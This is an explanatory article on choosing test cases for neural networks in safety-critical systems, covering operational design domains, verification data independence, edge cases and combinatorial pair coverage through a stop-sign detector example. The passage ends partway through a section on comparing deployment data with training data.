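# Choosing Test Cases for Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

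## Why neural networks need their own way of choosing tests

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Developers collect images, recordings or measurements, each with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match those answers. Carmakers use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to read scans, and aviation companies are trying them out for landing guidance. A wrong output can get someone hurt, so a test team has to check the trained network, which is one component of a larger vehicle or device, before anyone relies on it.

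No team can test a neural network on every possible input. One high-definition colour frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three values each, about 6.2 million numbers, and a vehicle's camera delivers a new frame every fraction of a second for years. The team has to choose a tiny fraction of the possible inputs so that the results are still informative about actual use. Engineers have faced the same problem with ordinary software for decades and have good methods for it, but most of those methods work badly on neural networks and some do not work at all.

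### How engineers choose tests for ordinary software

Conventional safety-critical software starts from written requirements. For example, a requirement for a braking function might state that the brakes shall engage when an obstacle is closer than 20 metres and the vehicle is moving faster than 5 km/h. Test engineers derive tests from that requirement, and more tests from the code written to satisfy it.

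| Technique | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based testing | Write at least one test for every requirement | Obstacle at 10 m, speed 30 km/h: the brakes engage |
| Equivalence classes | Group the inputs that the program should treat alike, and test one from each group | 10 m stands for every distance under 20 m |
| Boundary value analysis | Test at each limit and just to either side of it | 19.9 m, 20.0 m and 20.1 m |
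| Statement coverage | Run every line of code | One test in which the brakes engage, so that the braking line runs |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both ways | One test with braking, one without |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself | Three tests: both conditions true, only the distance condition false, only the speed condition false |

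The last three rows are forms of structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. MC/DC is the strictest of them, and aviation authorities expect it for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A decision built from ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but eleven tests can be enough to satisfy MC/DC.

This way of choosing tests depends on how people write programs. The programmer wrote one comparison for distance, so 10 metres and 12 metres follow the same path through the code, and a test of one also covers the other. Mistakes are common at the limits because it is easy to type "less than or equal to" where the requirement has "closer than", and the test at exactly 20.0 metres catches that mistake. When the test fails, someone finds the comparison, corrects it and runs the test again.

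### What goes wrong with a network

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a stop-sign detector for a road vehicle. The detector draws a labelled box around each sign in frames from a video camera, and other software in the vehicle uses the result to decide when to brake. A missed sign can send the vehicle into a junction at speed, and a false detection can make it stop in front of following traffic.

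Engineers can write a requirement for this detector. Paterson and colleagues, for example, ask for a correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the planned path. With ordinary software, engineers would break that requirement into smaller ones until each matched a few lines of code. With the detector they get stuck almost at once, because nobody can write down in pixel values what a stop sign looks like at dusk, in rain or behind a branch. That information is in the training examples instead. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, says in its guidance on autonomous systems that the data encodes the requirements only implicitly, so neither stakeholders nor developers can review them directly (SCSC, 2022). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made much the same point to a conference of aviation authorities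 (EASA, 2026). A tester who wants one test per requirement therefore has only a handful of requirements, each covering an enormous variety of images.

A wrong answer from a neural network is also much less informative than one from conventional software. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that mistakes a cat for a dog. No specific place in the code caused the error, so there is nothing to correct in the usual sense. Developers can retrain the network, but retraining changes many parameters at once and may spoil answers that were right before. It is more useful to look for a fault, meaning the shared cause of a group of mispredictions (single wrong outputs), such as too few training images of signs against a low sun.

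Structural coverage is even less useful. The code of a typical image-recognition network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, and any image runs nearly every line of it. A single photograph of a stop sign therefore achieves nearly full statement coverage but shows almost nothing about whether the network works correctly. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts about ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They concluded that the standard's source-code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks, which may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Researchers have proposed criteria that measure coverage of the activity inside the network instead.

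Equivalence classes fail for another reason. They need the program to treat similar inputs similarly, and EASA gives that property a formula in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). A model *f* is stable if a small change to an input *x* produces only a small change in the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here δ is the size of the change allowed in the input and ε is the size of the change tolerated in the output. The braking function breaks this rule at 20 metres, the limit set in the requirement, but a network can break it anywhere. In the best-known demonstration, which Wiesbrock cites, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers add noise too faint for a person to notice. A correct answer on one foggy image is therefore some evidence about other foggy images, but it cannot represent all of them in the way that a test at 10 metres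 represented a test at 12 metres.

Testers also need a source of correct answers, which they call the oracle. For the braking function, the requirement is the oracle, because anyone can use it to work out that the brakes should engage at 19.9 metres and 30 km/h. No such calculation exists for the detector, and if a reliable one did, nobody would need the network. A person therefore has to draw the box and choose the label for each image, so the size of the test set depends on how much labelling the team can pay for. People also disagree about labels. SCSC gives the example of someone walking next to a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If two labellers would answer differently, a recorded failure may not be a real one.

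This oracle problem has partial solutions. Simulated scenes come with labels, but they are not real. Wiesbrock notes that testers often use metamorphic testing, which compares two outputs with each other instead of comparing one output with a label. For example, if the detector finds a sign in a photograph, it should still find the sign after someone adds light fog to the image. This test needs no label, but it checks only consistency, so a detector that misses the sign in both images passes.

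### Development, internal test and verification data

Because the data takes over the role of the specification, it matters who has used which part of it. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), whose method Paterson and colleagues apply to the stop-sign detector, has developers generate three data sets. They build the network from the development data and use the internal test data to check and compare their attempts. The verification data stays separate from both and is used only to check whether the finished component meets its safety requirements.

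The names of the data sets vary, and one is misleading. EASA's "validation data set" is used to tune settings such as the number of layers, so it belongs to development despite its name.

Verification data must play no part in choosing between networks, because the chosen network's measured error rate on the data used to choose it tends to be too low. Suppose a team trains twenty candidate detectors that each miss 5% of signs in reality, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. By chance alone, the measured miss rates will scatter around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will show a miss rate of around 3.7%, well below its real rate, even though nobody trained on the test images.

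EASA distinguishes two kinds of independence. The first is independence between people, so the developer of an item should not be the only person who checks it. The second is independence between data sets, which must share no data and be, to a certain level, statistically independent. SCSC is firm about the first kind, but its definition allows verification data that is "possibly overlapping" with the developers' own. That overlap is hard to defend in a safety claim, because the network may already fit any shared image. For video, even a strict ban on shared files is not enough. Fifty consecutive frames of one stop sign are nearly the same picture, and a team that assigns frames at random will put that sign into all three sets. Splitting the data by location or by journey avoids this.

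A verification set also loses its independence when developers use its results to improve the detector. Paterson and colleagues describe a process in which developers collect more data for the conditions where verification failed. This is sensible, but once developers have studied the failed images and retrained on similar ones, the old verification set has become internal test data, and the next version of the detector needs a new verification set.

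### Boundary, edge and corner cases

EASA defines edge cases and corner cases in terms of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work, such as road types, weather and light. In an edge case, one ODD parameter has a rare value, while in a corner case at least two do at once. If dense fog and badly damaged signs are both rare, a sign in dense fog is an edge case and a badly damaged sign in dense fog is a corner case. Engineers also use "edge case" more loosely, for almost anything odd.

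These definitions rest on rarity alone, but many engineers also use the terms for extreme values. The two often differ. For example, darkness is at one end of the range of light, but night driving is common, so night is not an edge case under EASA's definition. Read literally, the definition of a corner case also excludes pairs of common values that rarely occur together, such as bright sun and heavy rain, because each value is common on its own. Test teams should look for such pairs anyway. The safest approach is to count a situation as an edge or corner case if it is either rare or extreme, and to record which applies.

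EASA uses separate terms for inputs outside the ODD. An outlier falls outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, and an "infeasible corner case" is one that the component was never intended to handle. A team may still want to run such inputs to see how the whole vehicle handles them, but a wrong output does not violate a requirement that applies only inside the ODD.

Two other terms needed here, "boundary case" and "known problematic input", are not defined by EASA. A boundary case is an input at or near a limit. This may be a limit of the ODD, such as the thickest fog in which the detector has to work, or the point at which the output changes from right to wrong. A tester can read the ODD's limits from a document but can find where the output changes only by running the network, and this may happen in ordinary daylight. A known problematic input is of a kind that analysis, incidents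 or earlier tests have already linked to failures. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues mention trees and advertising boards that the network may mistake for signs.

The wording may still change, because EASA (2026) has released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August.

### Three purposes of a test set

Teams test a component to find faults, estimate how often it will fail, or show that it meets a requirement. A set of images that works well for one of these purposes can be useless or misleading for another.

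The best images for finding faults are those the system is most likely to get wrong. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test data set as one that exercises the system with problematic inputs. They treat a fall in measured performance as a sign that newly added images are useful, and they saw such a fall when they extended the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. The resulting miss rate does not predict how often either system would miss its target in use, because the testers deliberately looked for images that would cause errors.

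To estimate the failure rate, by contrast, testers need images in the proportions the component will encounter in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs and is sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94% and would accept the product. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and would reject it, though both tested the same network carefully. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real frequencies. An unrepresentative test set can therefore still give a good estimate if the tester knows the profile and has enough images of each kind.

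Wiesbrock also argues that single failures are not very informative, and that one misclassification in 10,000 may well be satisfactory. Whether that rate is acceptable for a safety-critical component depends on where the failures occur. If they are scattered, the vehicle will probably detect the sign in the next frame. But the same average could also result from failures that all occur at one junction, where the evening sun stands behind the sign, and the vehicle could then miss that sign every clear evening.

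Showing that a requirement is met calls for a third kind of selection, because requirements usually have to hold across conditions, not just on average. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of weather, light and sign condition. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit. The team has to justify separately any claim that a score of 0.90 ensures detection in 95% of frames. Suppose that heavy fog appears in one frame in 1,000. A random sample of 5,000 frames works well for estimating the overall failure rate, but it will contain only about five foggy frames, and a single miss among them changes the measured failure rate in fog by 20 percentage points. The team therefore has to collect extra foggy frames, and the sample then no longer reflects how often fog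 occurs.

A team that needs all three answers can still use one pool of labelled images, as long as it records why each image was included and how often similar scenes occur on the road. The verification data must exclude images that developers have already used to find and repair faults.

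## Describing the deployment environment

A test team needs a list of things to vary, such as the amount of rain or the condition of the signs. Most of that list comes from the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD may begin as one sentence, such as "The vehicle will drive on British urban and rural roads, by day and by night, in rain but not in snow." The team then has to break the sentence into attributes, work out which of them affect the network, and divide each of those into levels it can test.

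### Listing the conditions

Engineers usually write an ODD as a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of attributes with a range of values for each. BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), a British specification, established such a taxonomy for automated vehicles. ISO used its content in ISO 34503 (2023), which is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, with or without a driver on call. The revised *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard and adds attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users. ISO 34503 covers how to write an ODD, but not how to test its attributes or monitor them on the road.

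Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapt the ISO layout for aircraft. They sort attributes into scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). In that layout, part of the ODD for a vehicle with a stop-sign detector might look like this, with invented values:

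| Group | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include | Urban, rural |
| Scenery | Road type | Exclude | Motorway |
| Environment | Rainfall | Include | 0–10 mm/h |
| Environment | Snowfall | Exclude | Any |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Include | 0–80 km/h |

An "include" line means that the vehicle must work at every included value in combination with every other included value, so under this table it must work at 80 km/h in 10 mm of rain per hour. Developers who want to allow 80 km/h only in the dry cannot express that here, and Werner and colleagues concede that their format cannot handle conditions that depend on one another or change over time. An "exclude" line means that the vehicle must not operate under those conditions, or must switch the function off. Anything absent from the table is assumed to be harmless, and the developers have to check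 that assumption separately.

An ontology adds the relations that a plain list lacks. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed. Werner and colleagues draw their ontology as a graph of things, attributes, relations and values. For the stop-sign detector, such a graph might show that a sign stands beside a road, that a tree can hide a sign and that the sun can be behind a sign. Drawing the graph is useful because each relation prompts a question. Somebody who sees that a tree can hide a sign will ask what else can, and add parked lorries to the list.

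### From the vehicle to the component

A neural network inside a vehicle needs its own operational design domain (ODD), because the vehicle's ODD includes some conditions that never reach the network and omits others that matter only to the network. European aviation guidance therefore uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" only for those of the machine-learning component. In the car industry, "ODD" usually means the whole vehicle's conditions, which causes confusion when engineers from the two industries talk.

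Werner and colleagues worked through this split for PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. Its neural networks replace lookup tables that are too large for the computers on an aircraft. One network outputs advice to climb or descend, and another outputs advice to turn.

The team first described who would use the system and how, and used that description to write the operational domain. They then broke the system into functions and checked which attributes affected each one. They dropped latitude for the climbing network because a vertical conflict is the same anywhere on Earth. They replaced altitude with the difference in altitude between two aircraft, because the network responds to that difference and not to the height of either aircraft. The range of the difference follows from other entries in the domain. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000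 feet per minute and the network's look-ahead time is up to 60 seconds, so two aircraft moving towards each other can close a gap of up to 10,000 feet.

The stop-sign detector needs the same kind of translation. The vehicle-level attribute is the distance to the sign, but the network receives only pixels. With a 60-degree lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 75-centimetre sign covers about 125 pixels at 10 metres and only 16 at 80 metres. Testers should therefore vary the size of the sign in the image.

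After translating the attributes, Werner and colleagues added sensor properties, drew an ontology to find missing attributes, and compared the result with existing standards and data sets. The ontology produced one new attribute, the pilot's reaction time. They also left a column for how each attribute's values are distributed, which matters for estimating failure rates.

Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in their ODD for the turning network, although their table has 18 rows. An earlier ODD for the same task, by the MLEAP research consortium, has six. The extra attributes can change what data a team collects. For instance, the six-attribute version does not mention the type of aircraft, so a data set that follows it could include helicopters, which manoeuvre differently.

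However, a longer list does not guarantee more varied tests. The list includes the pilot's reaction time and GPS error, but Werner and colleagues set the reaction time to zero seconds, in line with earlier research, and assumed that GPS has no error. A tester who follows the list would vary neither, although real pilots take time to react.

### What the stop-sign detector has to achieve

A list of conditions is of little use without a requirement that must hold across them. Paterson and colleagues derive this requirement from the vehicle's behaviour. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimates how many signs the vehicle will pass in that distance. Together these figures give the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the decision software then determine how many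 frames the detector must get right, and the vehicle's speed and brakes determine how far from the sign it must start doing so.

This is why the detector must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It must also place each real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and it may report a non-existent stop sign on the route in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the 1% limit would allow up to 18 false detections a minute, so the vehicle can be safe only if other software waits until the detector has reported a sign in several frames before braking.

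Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To calculate mAP, testers compare each box from the detector with the box a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area the two cover together. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Testers often accept a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

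The detector also attaches a confidence score to each box. Testers go through the boxes from the most to the least confident and keep track of two figures: precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs found so far. Suppose that the test images contain four stop signs and the detector produces five boxes:

| Box, by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
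|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each sign that the detector found contributes the precision at its point on the curve, and the missed sign contributes zero, so the average precision here is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision is the average of this value over all object classes, so it is also 0.69 when stop signs are the only class.

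A score of 0.90 does not ensure that the detector meets the original requirements. A detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, but it misses one sign in ten, twice as many as the vehicle can tolerate. If the vehicle estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box with half the true area can also reach an IoU of 0.5 while placing a sign at 80 metres about 33 metres too far away. Paterson and colleagues suggest justifying the threshold by calculating real distances from the development images. Measuring the three original requirements directly and reporting mAP alongside them would be simpler and safer.

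### Six features and their levels

Paterson and colleagues require the detector to keep its score of 0.90 across these features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The features are conditions that engineers knew or expected to cause trouble for the detector, with ranges set in discussion with domain experts. Testers can then tag every image with one level of each feature and count the images at each level. In the worked example, too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The method calls for data on every viable combination of levels, and the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added.

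This table is an illustration, and a real team would have to improve it. The levels "low", "medium" and "high" aren't defined by measurements, so two people could assign the same foggy image to different levels. Defining them by visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour would fix that. The table omits distance, even though the requirement includes a distance of 80 metres and a distant sign is much smaller in the image. It also omits snow, which is fine only if the vehicle's ODD excludes it. All six features describe how well the camera can see a sign that is there, so the team also needs a list of things that look like stop signs to test for false detections.

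### When the deployment changes

The list applies to one component in one deployment, so a team that reuses a network has to go through it again. Paterson and colleagues give the hypothetical example of developers who have German images for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. They propose finding and removing images of signs that do not apply in Britain, but this does not correct the position of the remaining signs. Germans drive on the right, so most of their stop signs stand to the right of the lane, while in Britain most stand to the left. The stop sign is a red octagon in both countries, but in Japan it is a red triangle pointing down. A team that changes country therefore also has to check the design of the sign, its position and the local signs that resemble it.

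The images in the example also come from a different camera. The developers accept them because the two cameras have the same resolution and perform comparably. This argument is weak by itself, since Werner and colleagues list a sensor's position, orientation and signal-to-noise ratio among the properties that can matter. A camera high in the cab of a lorry sees a sign from a different angle than one behind the windscreen of a small car. If the team cannot match such properties, it should add them to the list and vary them.

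To fit the detector onto a small computer in the vehicle, the developers compress it with TensorFlow Lite, a software library that stores the network's parameters at lower precision. The compressed network may perform worse, so the old results no longer count, and Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on the actual hardware. The list of test conditions stays the same because the environment hasn't changed. Conditions in which the original detector only just passed deserve particular attention, because a small loss of accuracy could make the compressed one fail.

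### Starting from what the vehicle has to do

An ODD describes where a vehicle drives but not what it must be able to do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 behaviours to try to fill that gap. Eight are for highways, eight for cities (such as stopping at stop signs) and five for freight hubs. For each behaviour, testers write down what triggers it, when it starts and ends, what the vehicle must detect, how to measure success and which conditions make it harder.

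Shinde and colleagues then cross the behaviours with a description of the environment in six layers, which they take from the German PEGASUS project. The layers are road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They write a family of test scenarios as

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

where *b* is a behaviour, ω is one choice of values from all six layers, and ⊗ means carrying out the behaviour under those values. In their own example, the vehicle changes lanes on a three-lane highway at night in the rain, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane 1.5 seconds from collision. The required gap grows because of the weather, by 20% in the illustration.

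Applying the method to the stop-sign case, which they do not do, shows why it helps. Paterson and colleagues' features mostly describe weather, light and the state of the sign. The other layers add a junction just over the brow of a hill, a temporary stop sign at roadworks, a bus that blocks the view until the last moment, and a digital map with no record of the sign. None of these situations is unusual, and the six features represent them, if at all, only as a percentage of obscuration.

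No test results support the taxonomy. Shinde and colleagues call it illustrative and incomplete, and say nobody has published a measure of how much of such a behaviour list a test suite covers. Their labels also need checking. For example, they classify stop-sign behaviour under legal compliance and do not list safety as a main concern there, although missing a stop sign is dangerous.

### Deriving the conditions from data

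All these methods rely on people to think of the conditions and set the ranges. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate the boundary of an ODD from records of actual operation. Each record is a point *x* with one coordinate per attribute, such as speed or altitude. After removing duplicates, they place a smooth bump over each recorded point *xᵢ*:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

The sum runs over the attributes *k*, and *wᵢₖ* is the width of the bump along each one. The bump has height 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. Bumps are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated records. An overall score, the affinity, combines all *N* of them:

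α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point, for example, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar records. If they also have examples from outside the ODD, they shrink the nearest bumps until the affinity at those points is low enough.

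They tested the method on the same two aircraft networks that Werner and colleagues used, for which the true ODD was known. They had 622,110 recorded states for the climbing network and 385,925 for the turning one, and checked a million sample points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the ODD, whatever the threshold. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those recorded, the method accepted only 59% of the sample points inside the true ODD for climbing and 46% for turning, because the recorded flights had never visited the rest.

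The obvious alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. It performs badly when the real ODD has a hole. Christensen and colleagues cut out a region where two aircraft were at nearly the same height seconds before meeting. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, against 4.2% for the new method and 0.55% once the new method had examples from the region. The new method loses this advantage against better statistical methods, and some standard density estimates separated inside from outside slightly more accurately on two-dimensional test shapes. Its main benefit is that it gives the same boundary whatever the order of the records, which makes the result easier to audit.

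The method goes wrong more easily with more attributes. On a five-dimensional test shape with 1,000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the shape. Calibrating the threshold on held-back records largely corrected this. But the stop-sign detector already has six features, not counting distance or road layout, and several of them have levels instead of continuous values, so a team would need a lot of data and careful calibration to use the method there.

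Christensen and colleagues also warn that the boundary shows where data is plentiful, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If drivers often pass a junction in blinding sun, that condition ends up inside the ODD whether or not the detector works in it. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement. Werner and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, are more cautious. They use existing data to look for new attributes but not to generate the ODD, because a data set may not represent the whole operating environment. Their approach seems right for a test team, because the calculation can correct the range of a recorded attribute but cannot discover one that nobody recorded.

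### Attributes that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that no team knows whether its list of attributes is complete. Paterson and colleagues say that the completeness of an ODD is still being researched. The rule that unlisted attributes have no effect can be wrong without anyone noticing. If nobody thought of wet leaves stuck to signs, the test set may contain no images of them, and the coverage figures will be just as high.

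The usual response is expert review. Werner and colleagues want specialists to check the operational design domain (ODD) independently against the relevant standards and against data sets that weren't used to write it. This catches many problems, particularly if the reviewers include people who drive or fly in the real conditions. But experts know which conditions are difficult for people, and a network can fail because of a texture or camera artefact that no human driver would notice. Driving experience is little help in predicting such failures.

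Monitoring a deployed system can find some of what reviewers miss. Paterson and colleagues distinguish checks that run while the system operates from slower reviews of whether the original analysis still holds. They report that a new hazard was found after the deployment of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to its hazard analysis. Many monitors, however, compare current conditions with the ODD, so they do not track parameters that the ODD omits. Werner and colleagues make this point about the six-attribute aircraft ODD.

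Monitoring the detector's results avoids this problem. If a vehicle detects a stop sign at 20 metres but missed it at 70, it has probably recorded a failure without anyone having to name the cause in advance. Engineers can collect these failures and compare them with the list. If they cluster in heavy fog, the list already covers the cause and the team needs more foggy images. If they cluster in dry, clear daylight with clean, fully visible signs, the list is missing something, and the team should look at what those images have in common. This method misses signs that the vehicle never detects, so the team also needs another record of where the signs are, such as a map.

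Each round of this improves the list but doesn't prove it complete. A team that cannot accept the remaining uncertainty can narrow the ODD. For example, a shuttle bus on a fixed route passes the same few stop signs every day, so engineers can inspect every one.

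## Covering combinations of conditions

After listing the conditions, a team has to decide which combinations to test. The six features that Paterson and colleagues chose for the stop-sign detector have three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One of these is a badly damaged, half-hidden sign in heavy rain, heavy fog and darkness, and a team could wait years for a chance to photograph it.

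Testers of ordinary software have the same problem, and they usually cover every pair of settings, or every group of three or four, instead of every full combination. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites earlier findings that most software faults involve interactions between only two, three or four components. Those findings come from conventional software, and a neural network may fail only when five conditions coincide. Covering every pair therefore spreads the tests widely but doesn't ensure that they will catch most faults.

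### Counting the pairs

A *t*-way combination is a choice of *t* features with one level for each. "Heavy rain with severe damage" is a 2-way combination, or pair. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues define the *t*-way coverage of a data set *D* as

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where |Dₜ| is the number of different *t*-way combinations that appear in the data and |Uₜ| is the number that are possible. For the stop-sign features and *t* = 2, the number of possible pairs is 183:

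| Features in the pair | Ways to choose the features | Pairs of levels for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with four levels | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| One with four, one with three | 9 | 12 | 108 |
| Two with three levels | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All | 15 | | 183 |

Every image has a level for each feature, so it covers 15 pairs at once. Dividing 183 by 15 suggests that 13 images might be enough. However, rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, and an image can show only one of them, so the team needs at least 16. A set might begin like this:

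| Test | Rain | Fog | Glare angle | Light | Obscured | Damage | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | Normal | None | None | 15 |
| 2 | Low | Low | None | Bright | 50% | Severe | 15 |
| 3 | Medium | Low | 60 | Dark | None | None | 14 |
| 4 | High | None | 60 | Bright | 50% | Minor | 14 |

Test 3 repeats one pair from test 1 (an unobscured sign with no damage), and test 4 repeats one from test 2 (bright light with half the sign obscured). The four tests therefore cover 58 of the 183 pairs, or 32%. The team can reach 182 pairs with 12 more well-chosen tests, and a seventeenth test covers the last one. Taking 10,000 photographs of clean, unobscured signs in normal, dry daylight without fog or glare covers only 15 pairs, or 8%.

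Covering all 847 groups of three levels takes at least 64 tests, because rain, fog and glare alone have 64 combinations. The 17 tests that cover every pair include at most 340 of the 847 groups.

### Removing impossible combinations

Test 3 combines darkness with glare, which is impossible if "glare" means glare from the sun. In that case, the team should remove the three pairs that combine darkness with a glare angle, leaving 180 pairs and 1,296 full combinations.

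Deleting test 3 is not enough, because it also covered possible pairs, such as medium rain in the dark, that another test must now cover. Removing the three impossible pairs raises the minimum number of tests from 16 to 18. Darkness now has to appear without glare at each of the four rain levels, which takes four tests. Normal and bright light without glare take two more, and each of the three glare angles needs four tests, one per rain level.

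Every exclusion also raises the coverage percentage, because it makes the denominator smaller. A team that wrongly calls a pair impossible will report better coverage while missing a real condition. For example, a team might exclude low sun in heavy rain, but drivers meet it when a shower passes in the evening. Each exclusion needs a written reason, which someone should check against recordings from the road. The team may also find that it has defined a feature badly. For example, test 3 was possible if oncoming headlights count as glare.

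### Asking for more tests where it matters

Plain pair coverage counts a pair as covered after one image, whether the pair is harmless or dangerous. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts give each level a weight. The number of images that a pair needs is the product of its two weights. If heavy rain and heavy fog each have a weight of 3, for example, the team needs nine images that show both. For pairs, the coverage is then

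coverage = Σ min(nₚ, rₚ) / Σ rₚ

where *nₚ* is the number of images that show pair *p*, *rₚ* is the number required, and the sums run over all possible pairs. Taking the smaller of the two numbers means that a thousand extra images of an easy pair cannot make up for a missing one.

Cheng and colleagues call this projection coverage, because it covers only a few features at a time. The reduction in combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features with three levels each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairwise combinations.

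Cheng and colleagues built a tool that finds the combination that would add the most coverage and creates an image of it in a driving simulator. In their example, a detector for vehicles ahead, the features were the weather, the curve of the road, the number of lanes, the lane in use and whether there was a vehicle ahead or oncoming. The tool started with five random images and covered every possible pair by adding six more. It excluded driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which is impossible. The example shows that a team can fill gaps automatically, but Cheng and colleagues did not run a detector on the images, so it doesn't show whether the extra images find faults. The method also depends on the experts' weights, so a level that they wrongly consider harmless gets few tests.

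### Covering situations as well as images

The pairs so far describe single images, but a vehicle also has to deal with other road users over several seconds. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) applies the same idea to what a robot or vehicle encounters. In its example, roads can leave a junction in any of four directions, which gives 15 junction shapes. The vehicle has to meet a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian at each shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover. Testing the shapes and road users separately would leave only 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only when a bicycle crosses a particular kind of junction.

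Alexander and colleagues prefer to tick a box only after the two have interacted, because a simulated map may contain a crossroads and a lorry that never meet. Even an interaction may be too easy a test, and they admit that a team could tick all 60 boxes without running a useful one. Suppose, for example, that the vehicle's software assumes that bicycles accelerate like cars. The fault might show only if the bicycle and the vehicle turn across each other's paths at the right moment, and the boxes do not specify directions or timing. They suggest filling each box several times, perhaps ten, with randomly varied runs.

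Every coverage criterion relies on the assumption that the system behaves, or at least fails, the same way throughout a box. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis. Equivalence classes in ordinary software rely on the same assumption, but it is often false for neural networks. The team needs a reason to believe it, such as experience of what caused problems in similar systems.

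### Comparing deployment with the data

Coverage of the whole table does not tell a team whether its data suits a particular place. For that it needs to find the combinations that occur in deployment but not in its training or test data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, a paper from Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, proposed a measure of the difference between two data sets, *A* and *B*:

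SDCCₜ(B, A) = |Bₜ \ Aₜ| / |Bₜ|

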